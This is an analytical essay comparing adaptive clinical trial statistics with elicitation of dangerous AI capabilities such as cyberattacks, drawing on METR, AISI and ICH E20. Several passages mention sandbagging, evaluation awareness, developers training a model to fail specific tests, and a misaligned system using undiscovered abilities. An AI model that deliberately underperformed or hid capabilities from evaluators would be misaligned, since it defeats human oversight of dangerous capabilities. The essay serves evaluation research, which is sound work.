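# Where the adaptive clinical trial fails as a model for eliciting dangerous AI capabilities

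## Adaptive clinical trials, capability elicitation and why they are compared

An adaptive clinical trial tests a medical treatment under a plan that lets investigators change the design in response to interim results. They may stop early, recruit more patients than they first intended, or drop a dose that is doing badly. The plan must set out the possible changes before the trial begins, because investigators who alter a study in response to its own data can unintentionally reach a conclusion that is due to chance.

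Capability elicitation is a newer practice with a similar hazard. It means adjusting prompts, tools, scaffolding, computing budget or fine-tuning to find out what a trained AI model can do. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it work in steps, such as running a command and then reading the output. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers and government institutes use elicitation to check whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into computer networks. A model's first reply to a plain request is a poor guide to whether it has such a capability, so evaluators keep changing their methods as they test. Medical statisticians have already developed a set of safeguards for studies that change along the way, so the adaptive trial is an obvious place to borrow from.

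### Trials that change by plan

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical standards, endorsed the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* on 25 June 2025. The guideline defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" to a trial based on an interim analysis, which is a look at the accumulating data before the trial ends. The protocol must specify the possible changes before the trial starts. The definition therefore excludes amendments proposed because the interim results were surprising, and changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. For example, a trial does not become adaptive because investigators raise the dose halfway through in response to a rival company's newly reported study.

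E20 appears to still be a draft. The version that the US Food and Drug Administration released for comment, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labelled "Not for implementation". ICH's Assembly met in Prague in November 2026 and announced the adoption of a guideline on stability testing on 19 November, according to *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, a news item from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The society's summary does not mention E20, but this is only weak evidence that the Assembly took no action on the draft, and the wording may still change.

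ICH gives the example of a two-stage trial with a choice between doses. Suppose a company has two candidate doses of a blood-pressure drug. Before recruiting anyone, it fixes the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study will estimate. This might be the average difference in blood pressure after twelve weeks between the drug group and the placebo group, whether or not the patients kept taking their tablets. Because the dose has not yet been chosen, there are two estimands, one for each dose, and ICH expects the protocol to define both in full.

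In the first stage, 300 patients receive the low dose, the high dose or placebo, with 100 in each group. The interim analysis follows, and the company may give it to an independent data monitoring committee to keep the results from the people who run the trial. This committee is outside the sponsor, sees the unblinded interim data and recommends whether to continue or adapt. The planned adaptation might be to keep whichever dose has the larger effect. In the second stage, another 200 patients receive that dose or placebo, and the final analysis combines the two stages by a method that the protocol specified in advance.

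That method has to correct for how the dose was chosen. If neither dose works, the one with the better first-stage results will still beat placebo in that stage by about 0.4 standard errors on average, because the investigators chose the dose that did better by chance. (A standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation in the comparison.)

ICH asks the protocol to state an *anticipated* rule, which the committee can depart from. If both doses lower blood pressure equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be free to recommend the lower one, and the guideline favours statistical methods that stay valid when it does so. There is less flexibility in the criteria for stopping early for efficacy, or in how the analysis will combine the stages, because control of false positives depends on fixing these in advance.

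E20 covers five types of adaptation. The right-hand column of the table below gives the nearest thing an evaluator of an AI model might change, and does not come from ICH. In the table, a configuration is one combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and fine-tuning under which evaluators test a model.

| Adaptation in E20 | What changes in a trial | Nearest counterpart in elicitation |
|---|---|---|
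| Early trial stopping | The trial ends at an interim analysis, because the treatment clearly works or has little prospect of working | Evaluators stop once the model reaches a set score, or once further changes no longer help |
| Sample size adaptation | Investigators recruit more or fewer patients | Evaluators add tasks, or run each task more often |
| Population selection | Recruitment narrows to a group of patients who seem to benefit | Evaluators concentrate on a kind of task at which the model does well |
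| Treatment selection | Investigators drop a dose or a drug | Evaluators keep the best configuration and drop the rest |
| Adaptation to participant allocation | A larger share of new patients goes to one group | A larger share of the computing budget goes to promising configurations |

The counterparts are close enough to be useful, but the two fields start from opposite presumptions about adaptation. ICH wants sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in a confirmatory trial, and to give "a clear and compelling justification" for having any. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies and European industry groups objected to this because they thought it harder to justify an adaptive design than an ordinary one. In elicitation, evaluators must instead justify the decision to stop adapting, because an evaluator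 who stops after a low score on one prompt has not done the job.

### Why the rules come first

Adaptive trials need rules even when everyone behaves well, because repeated testing produces more false positives. Suppose a drug does nothing and the investigators use the usual 5% significance level. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false positive, which here means concluding that a useless drug works. If they test both halfway through and at the end, and announce success if either test is significant, that chance rises above 5%.

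Write Z₁ for the test statistic at the halfway point and W for the same statistic computed from the second half of the patients alone. With a useless drug, both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the statistic for the full data is

Z₂ = (Z₁ + W) / √2.

Z₁ and Z₂ each have a 5% chance of falling outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which counts as a significant result. Because Z₂ includes the data behind Z₁, the two are correlated, and both fall outside the range in about 1.7% of trials. The chance that at least one does is therefore 5% + 5% − 1.7%, or about 8%. The same reasoning gives about 14% for five equally spaced looks and about 19% for ten. The data are unaltered, so the extra error comes entirely from having more chances to get a significant result.

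Trial statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of error across all looks is no more than 5%. Other adaptations cause comparable errors when the analysis ignores them. According to ICH, changing the sample size in response to the effect seen so far can more than double a trial's false-positive rate. Early stopping also distorts the estimate of how well a drug works, because trials are more likely to stop when the data look extreme. A drug that passes such a trial may well work, but probably less well than the reported estimate suggests.

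Statisticians can make these corrections only if they know how many looks there were and what would have happened after each. This is the practical argument for preregistration, which means recording a study's questions, methods and decision rules before anyone collects its data.

### How an elicitation campaign runs

An invented example shows where the same freedom enters the testing of AI models. A developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 40% (20) of 50 cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web server, with one attempt at each task. The 40% is a capability threshold, a level of performance that triggers safeguards or restrictions. The evaluators reserve these 50 tasks, the test set, for the final measurement and use a separate development set to improve their configuration. The result would be a false positive if they concluded that the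 model has a capability it lacks, and a false negative if they concluded that it lacks one it has, much as a trial may miss a drug's real effect.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an example set of elicitation guidelines, an early written procedure for such work. The guidelines are meant to produce a test-set score that represents what the model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, without evaluators having to do all of that enhancement themselves. METR was concerned that a thief or an employee might fine-tune the model, and that a large public might stumble on prompts the evaluators never thought of. It was also concerned that a developer might have altered the model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to do when evaluators use active elicitation.

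Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it a command line, let it reason step by step, and provide a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the one that performs best. They then run the model on the development set and classify the failures.

METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. For example, a bug may have cut off the task instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably correct. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. The remaining category is the *tradeoff*, where a fix for one task could do harm on others. An agent that checks each step carefully may run out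 of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry may make it do worse on other tasks.

The evaluators fix what they can, run the model again and repeat. They may stop once no spurious failures remain and they have either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five most important and found new types replacing them. They use the test set only after this stage. Real failures on the test set normally count as failures. If a failure is spurious, the evaluators may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They may treat tradeoffs the same way, or try to fix them during development and count any that remain against the model.

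The choice among those options can change the result. Suppose the model in the invented evaluation solves 15 of the 50 tasks, and 7 of its 35 failures are spurious. The evaluators rerun those 7 with the faults fixed, and the model solves 4 of them, for a total of 19, or 38%. If they had counted all 7 as successes instead, the total would have been 22, or 44%. METR permits either treatment, but here the first puts the model below the threshold and the second puts it above. Evaluators who wait until they have seen the scores to pick a treatment are therefore at least partly choosing the result, which they can avoid by picking one beforehand.

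METR builds in checks. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts of the test runs and see whether the evaluators classified each failure correctly. A development score far above the test score suggests that the configuration is overfitted to the development tasks. Erratic results from repeated runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, suggest a problem with the task or the elicitation. If the evaluators' decisions to exclude or redo runs significantly lower the score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. The evaluators' discretion may therefore raise the score but not significantly lower it. No drug regulator would accept such a one-sided rule from a sponsor, and it makes sense here only because the evaluators' main fear is missing a dangerous capability.

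Under the guidelines, evaluators should also try the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities they already know, such as GPT-4. In a trial this would be a positive control, a case with a known effect, included to show that the study could have detected one. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the performance of the model being evaluated, and ideally another team then tries to prove them wrong. The second team is looking for the elicitation shortfall, the gap between the best performance the evaluators reached and the best that the relevant users could reach.

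METR was proposing this method and had not yet used it for a full evaluation. It also had not shown by experiment that its types of failure are natural groups or that they respond to fixes as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published later by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is closer to ordinary experimental practice. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study first. Researchers must also guard against data leakage, in which test material gets into the data used for development, and they report both failed and successful attempts within the institute. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have, so careless elicitation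 could greatly underestimate a model's capabilities.

Part of the checklist is hard to specify in advance. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and it treats the more intuitive elements, which arise in designing prompts and building scaffolds, as norms that are still evolving. Evaluators have most of their freedom in these elements. They can easily commit to a pilot study in a protocol, but it is much harder to include a prompt that someone will only think of on the third day.

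AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A lone amateur and a well-funded criminal group would get different results from the same model. The size of an elicitation shortfall therefore depends on whose performance the evaluators are trying to match.

### The case for the comparison

Trialists and evaluators both have to adapt as they learn during the study without letting that flexibility determine the result. In the invented evaluation, suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks on any run, whatever the prompt, so its true ability is below the threshold. It will still solve at least 20 tasks by luck in about 8.5% of runs. If the evaluators try ten prompts on the test set and report the best run, the chance that it reaches 20 is about 59%, even though no prompt improved the model's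 performance. This is the repeated-looks problem again, but worse than with ten looks at a trial, because each run is a fresh draw, while successive looks at a trial share most of their data.

The freedom can also push the score down. A team that stops after its first configuration, or counts refusals as "real" failures, can report that a capable model is safe even though each step looks like a reasonable technical judgement. Trial methodologists have long studied how individually proper decisions can together produce a misleading result. They generally separate the data that guide a choice from the data that confirm it or, where the two overlap, correct the analysis for the overlap. METR takes the first approach by using separate development and test sets.

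Under METR's procedure, evaluators who have opened the test set inspect the failures, fix some of them and run the tasks again, so they are adapting the study on the basis of its own interim data. The adaptive trial is the right comparison for that stage, and ICH's demand for planning in advance is most relevant there. If evaluators changed nothing after opening the test set, elicitation would be more like an ordinary drug programme, in which loose exploratory studies are followed by a fixed confirmatory one.

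The resemblance is in the structure of the problem. In four respects the circumstances differ:

- A trial estimates the average effect of a treatment across a group of patients, whereas elicitation looks for the upper limit of what a model can do.
- A drug cannot try to fail, but a model may engage in sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, by its own choice or because someone trained or told it to, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is facing a test, can make this easier.
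- The sponsor of a trial usually hopes for a positive result, while the developer of a model may prefer a negative one, since a positive finding can bring restrictions, cost and delay.
- Trial statistics rest on a sample of patients and most elicitation has no such sample, the exception being the human uplift trial, a randomised experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model.

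## Measuring an upper bound instead of an average effect

A randomised trial estimates the difference between two averages. Write Y(1) for a patient's outcome on the drug and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome on placebo. Nobody can observe both in one patient, but random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance, so the difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of

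δ = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over the patients whom the trial represents. As the trial recruits more patients, the estimate settles on δ.

Elicitation has a different estimand. Let p(c) be the share of tasks that a model would solve on average under configuration c, and let C be the set of all configurations that a relevant user could reach. Evaluators want the highest value of p(c) anywhere in that set:

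p* = max p(c), over all c in C.

Each p(c) is an ordinary average, and evaluators can measure it as precisely as they like by running more tasks. The maximum over C is harder to measure because they can try only a few members of C, which also includes prompts nobody has written and scaffolds nobody has built.

A trial that chooses between doses is also, to a limited extent, a search for a maximum, and it can miss the best dose. ICH expects sponsors to have studied a wider range of doses in earlier trials, and asks them to work out how likely the interim analysis is to select the better candidate. But missing the best dose does not make the trial's conclusion false. If a company tests 10 mg and 20 mg when 40 mg would have been best, it can still correctly report that 20 mg lowers blood pressure, and 20 mg is the dose doctors will prescribe. A claim that a model cannot break into a network,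 however, also covers configurations that the evaluators never ran, and an attacker can use those.

### Selection error and elicitation shortfall

Suppose the evaluators try several configurations and report the best observed score. Write ĉ for the configuration that came out on top and p̂(ĉ) for its observed score. The error in the report is

p̂(ĉ) − p* = [p̂(ĉ) − p(ĉ)] + [p(ĉ) − p*].

The first bracket is the *selection error*, the observed score of the chosen configuration minus its true score. On average it is zero or positive. The winning score is at least as high as the observed score of whichever tried configuration is truly best, so its average is at least that configuration's true score, and the winner's true score cannot be higher than that. The second bracket is the elicitation shortfall, written here as a negative number. It can never be positive, because p* is the maximum over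 a set that contains ĉ. (This assumes that the evaluators use only means that the relevant users also have.)

In the earlier example, evaluators tried ten prompts on the 50 cyber tasks, and the true score was 30% under every prompt. The standard deviation of a single score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 30 + 1.54 × 6.5 = 40%, which is the capability threshold. Suppose an eleventh configuration, with a debugging tool that nobody thought to connect, would reach 55%.

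| | Best of ten scores on the same tasks | Chosen configuration on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 40% | 30% |
| Selection error | +10 points | 0 |
| Elicitation shortfall | −25 points | −25 points |
| Total error | −15 points | −25 points |

The fresh test set removed the selection error, but it also moved the reported score further from the maximum. The correction is still worth making, because luck would have added the same ten points if 30% had been the true maximum. The inflated score therefore contains no information about the eleventh configuration. However, evaluators who follow this sound statistical practice will report a score well below the threshold for a model that can exceed that threshold by 15 points.

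More data would not help, because it would only make the same estimate more precise. With 5,000 fresh tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.65 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29% to 31%. The corrections trial statisticians use have the same limit, because they adjust for choosing among the trial's arms and cannot adjust for an arm that nobody included.

Selection error is still worth removing, and it can enter in less obvious ways. ICH warns that it arises even when a sponsor selects the treatment by a different endpoint that predicts the primary one. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they chose a configuration by the number of steps it completed and then reported full solutions from the same runs. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) describes another case. A model often scores higher when it samples several answers and a verifier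 keeps the best, and evaluators may pick the number of samples from a curve of these scores. Because they look at every point before choosing, they need an error band that covers the whole curve. On a 100-question benchmark, a standard fixed design needs 192,000 generated answers to certify 64 points on the curve to within about 3 percentage points.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends repeated runs once an estimate is precise or stable enough. In AISI's tests, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs without affecting the score estimates. Such methods can estimate p(ĉ) precisely with fewer runs, but they do not reduce the shortfall.

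### How far scores rise with effort

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the best-known example of a shortfall. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. The first scaffold was evidently poor, so the case shows that a shortfall can be enormous, but not how large it usually is today.

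Most of the recent evidence comes from varying the token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests by the institute that allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and parallel tests by the security company Irregular that allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that helped the model keep track of earlier work that no longer fit in its context window. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

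Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also gives a hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute then took the question beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, with larger budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer. The table gives the average gains on the five benchmarks for which they had a usual published budget. The last column spreads each gain evenly over the increase in budget on a logarithmic scale.

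| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
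| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the researchers raised its budget by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the new limit. HealthBench is the clearest case of a budget that was already large enough. The two largest average gains are uncertain because their spreads are almost as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems.

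The cyber results are more worrying for anyone who wants an upper bound. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which require finding a hidden string by breaking a system's security. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

Even a flat curve is weak evidence that the model has reached its maximum. On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped, but McFadyen and colleagues divided the same token budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed. On a pass-or-fail version of the scores, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Some of that gain would be useless to a person who could not tell which of the ten answers was good. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than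 with one long one, so the best way to use a token budget depends on the model and the task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures the effect of a larger token budget using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because AISI had earlier put the longest task in that suite at 12 hours. The newest models in that earlier analysis, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, already solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. When a model solves nearly every task, extra elicitation can barely raise its score, and evaluators cannot tell how far the score understates its capability.

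AISI also tests models on simulated computer networks that take many steps to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI first evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview on such networks, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later tested a newer version of the model on The Last Ones and found that its average progress levelled off before that limit, high but short of completion.

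Other groups have also generally found that budgets matter, though their results are less uniform. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that performance kept improving, but with diminishing gains. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly under tight cost limits because its tokens were expensive, but it could achieve the best results with enough money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending helped agents on Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises, but did not meaningfully improve their results on a defensive benchmark.

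Evaluators can find out whether a token limit is too low only by raising it, because checking whether failed runs hit the limit doesn't reliably show whether a larger budget would help. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 8 runs on two design tasks. When the researchers doubled the limit without telling the agent, it passed 4 of 4. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a model that ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, and a substantially larger budget made a negligible difference.

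A budget curve also covers just one dimension of C. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents trying to improve another model through further training. On easier tasks, most of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder ones, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one. If the maximum depends on a strategy that the agent never tries, the curve could level off far below p*.

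### Fixing the actor, the budget and the time

The main reply is that the maximum is vague only because C is vague. Once evaluators specify who is using the model, with what budget and by what date, C becomes a definite set and they can try to estimate p*.

Official guidance already leans toward matching elicitation to an evaluation's objective and the model's potential users. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to elicit capabilities to the level their objective requires, which need not be the upper bound. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, calls for risk assessments to consider the computing resources foreseeably available when people use the model. An appendix to the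 code also requires elicitation to match the abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Fixing the budget is not enough to measure an upper bound, because the evaluator must still search over all the algorithms that fit within it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines a model's expected performance at a budget B and calls this "the estimand for capability claims". The definition assumes a particular algorithm for using the budget, so it corresponds to p(c) for one configuration.

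Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its researchers specified an actor in more detail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that adversary, they first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on easier capture-the-flag challenges, used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final measurement.

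On OpenAI's own biology evaluations, the resulting model beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. The exercise is a good example of a defined estimand, but its result is still only the best score observed. The researchers relied mainly on further reinforcement learning and only briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding in the cyber work, so another team with the same budget might have reached a higher score.

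An attacker with far fewer resources can also gain a lot. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical adversary with eight hours on a single H100 chip and no outside help. The adversary could repeat attempts, extend each attempt, let the model refine its own prompt or workflow, or fine-tune the model on its own successes. Performance on beginner-level hacking tasks rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, measured on 36 tasks kept separate from the 54 used for development.

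They also point out that some targets don't allow repeated attempts. An attacker can try to decode a file on a laptop as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. C therefore depends on both the target and the attacker, and a score from ten attempts would overstate what the model can do against a system that permits only one.

The token budget that evaluators choose can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the model in the invented evaluation solves 30% of the tasks with 10 million tokens each, and every doubling adds 3 points, in keeping with the logarithmic pattern that AISI found. It will solve 39% with 80 million tokens, just below the 40% threshold, and 42% with 160 million, just above it. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker who could afford 80 million tokens per task can afford 160 million. An upper bound for a given sum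 of money therefore needs a date, and the developer has to revise it as prices fall and methods improve.

Money is a weak constraint at the levels AISI tested. A run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a limit of 2.5 million tokens is hard to defend as a model of any determined attacker, even an amateur. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a higher cost may simply mean the model is doing a larger task, for which a human would also charge more. An attacker deciding whether a long run is worthwhile would presumably compare its cost with the price of hiring an expert.

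### Bounding people and bounding inputs

The shortfall is negative only while evaluators stay within C, so they can try to reverse it by searching outside C. If they have better tools than the relevant users, they may find a configuration there that scores higher than anything those users could achieve. That score would be an upper bound on what those users could get from the model, though not on everything the model can do.

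Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Josh Clymer, describes *human-bounding elicitation*, in which a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The argument depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

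Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, though they accept that evaluations could in principle do this for misuse. They note that evaluators can have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. But they think current evaluations very probably fall short, because they miss some routes to harm or elicit too little of the model's capability.

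The argument is weakest against well-resourced attackers. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a nation state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate. The evaluators' advantages also disappear if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Wallace and colleagues could still claim an advantage because they had OpenAI's best internal training methods, but they could not know how long it would last.

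Clymer restricts the argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because no red team can match the work that the whole machine-learning research community will do over the coming years. If a model stays on secure servers, its developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the model's capabilities have become dangerous. If the weights have been published, a later test may still reveal the danger, but nobody can recall the copies.

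Clymer's other category is *generalization-bounding elicitation*, which aims to bound what a model might do if inputs in deployment "unlock" dangerous behaviour. A model working as an autonomous agent will encounter documents, tools and situations that evaluators did not create. These could unlock a dangerous capability even if nobody is looking for it, so fixing an actor and a budget does not define C. Barnett and Thiergart consider this the harder case because a misaligned system might use abilities that human evaluators had failed to discover.

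A developer can argue for such a bound in two ways. One is to prompt a version of the model that has been trained to comply with every request. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, then argues that this training would have removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. The other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. The developer must then argue that any underperformance in the test would also have appeared during training, and that training penalised and removed it.

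Both arguments can fail even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. With only five dangerous tasks for training and five for testing, the model may have a weakness on one test task that it doesn't have on any training task. Human demonstrations may also teach the model the wrong approach. Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that had learned to imitate the experts might therefore do worse than one left to work in its own way.

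Fine-tuning may also fail to elicit some abilities. Clymer gives the example of a model that can keep learning for a month as it works, although its developers have no practical way to train it over so long a period. The most direct test would be to let the model work for a month and see what it had learned, but AISI observes that rapid release cycles are leaving evaluators with less time while evaluations are getting longer.

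## Error control and stopping rules when the costly mistake is a missed capability

Evaluators with only a few weeks before a release need a rule for when to stop testing, and trial statisticians have well-developed rules for this. In a group sequential trial, investigators analyse the data at planned points and can stop at any of them for efficacy, because the treatment clearly works, or for futility, because the trial is unlikely to show that it does. Statisticians design both rules on the assumption that approving a useless drug is the worse mistake. For evaluators, missing a dangerous capability is worse, so they can't copy either rule unchanged.

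### Efficacy boundaries and futility rules

An efficacy boundary is the value that the test statistic must exceed at a given look for the investigators to stop and declare success. In a trial with one look halfway through and another at the end, using the ordinary cut-off of 1.96 at both looks gives a false-positive rate of about 8%. Pocock's boundary, published in 1977, raises the cut-off to 2.18 at both looks, which brings the rate back to 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, published in 1979, uses about 2.80 halfway and 1.98 at the end, so stopping early takes much stronger evidence, but the final test is barely stricter than in a trial with no interim look.

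The correction matters more when there are many looks. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 looks and found that uncorrected monitoring raised the false-positive rate to 13–15%, against a target of 2.5%. With a suitable boundary, the trial met the target and still detected a real effect 86% of the time.

Futility rules are looser. ICH recommends making them non-binding, so investigators may continue a trial even after it meets the criterion for stopping. Ignoring the rule doesn't raise the false positive rate above the planned level, because statisticians set the efficacy boundary as if the trial will never stop for futility, and such a stop can only reduce the chance of a false positive. A binding rule would allow a slightly lower efficacy boundary, but ignoring it would then produce too many false positives. ICH also points out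 that the decision to stop often depends on more than the primary endpoint, for example on safety data.

Stopping a trial for futility too soon doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it does raise the false-negative rate. ICH is less strict about false negatives. It expects sponsors to keep the false-positive rate below a threshold fixed in advance, but only to evaluate whether the trial has adequate power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a real effect.

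Drug regulators have good reason to guard more strictly against approving a useless drug than against rejecting a good one. A useless drug exposes many patients to side effects and may draw them away from a treatment that works. Rejecting a good drug also harms patients, but they keep their existing treatments, and the sponsor has a strong incentive to try again. In tests for dangerous AI capabilities, a false negative is the worse error because a dangerous model can go into use without the safeguards it needs, whereas a false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards.

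### What happens when evaluators copy the correction

Suppose evaluators test 20 configurations on the 50 cyber tasks, and one configuration has a true score of 55%, above the 40% threshold. They follow the trial convention and presume the model is below the threshold until they have statistically significant evidence that it isn't.

If the true score were exactly 40%, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a score of at least 40 + 1.645 × 6.9 = 51.4%. The observed score of the 55% configuration has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so it falls below 51.4% about 30% of the time.

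But the evaluators have run 20 tests, so a trial statistician might apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each configuration would then have to pass at the 0.25% level, which requires a score of 40 + 2.81 × 6.9 = 59.4%, higher than the configuration's true score.

| Rule for concluding that the model is above 40% | Score needed | Chance of missing the 55% configuration |
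|---|---|---|
| Accept any score of 40% or more | 40% | under 2% |
| One-sided test at the 5% level | about 51% | about 30% |
| The same test with a Bonferroni correction for 20 configurations | about 59% | about 74% |

These figures use the normal approximation. The required score also rises with each configuration the evaluators add, so a more thorough search would make them less likely to report a capability they had found.

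Evaluators could avoid the Bonferroni correction by choosing one configuration on the development set and testing only that one, but they would still miss the capability 30% of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 5% would take about 118 tasks for a single test, or 214 with the correction for 20 tests.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that human uplift trials have enough participants for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, at the 5% significance level. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report corrected and uncorrected results together. Trials commonly use 80% power, but even 95% only makes a miss as likely as a false alarm. Researchers who think a miss is worse might want higher power still.

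### When one success is enough

Some thresholds concern a single achievement, such as taking over a well-defended network without help. A model meets such a threshold if it succeeds under at least one configuration. One genuine success proves this, even if the evaluators tried 500 other prompts first, because extra attempts cannot produce a genuine success from a model that lacks the ability.

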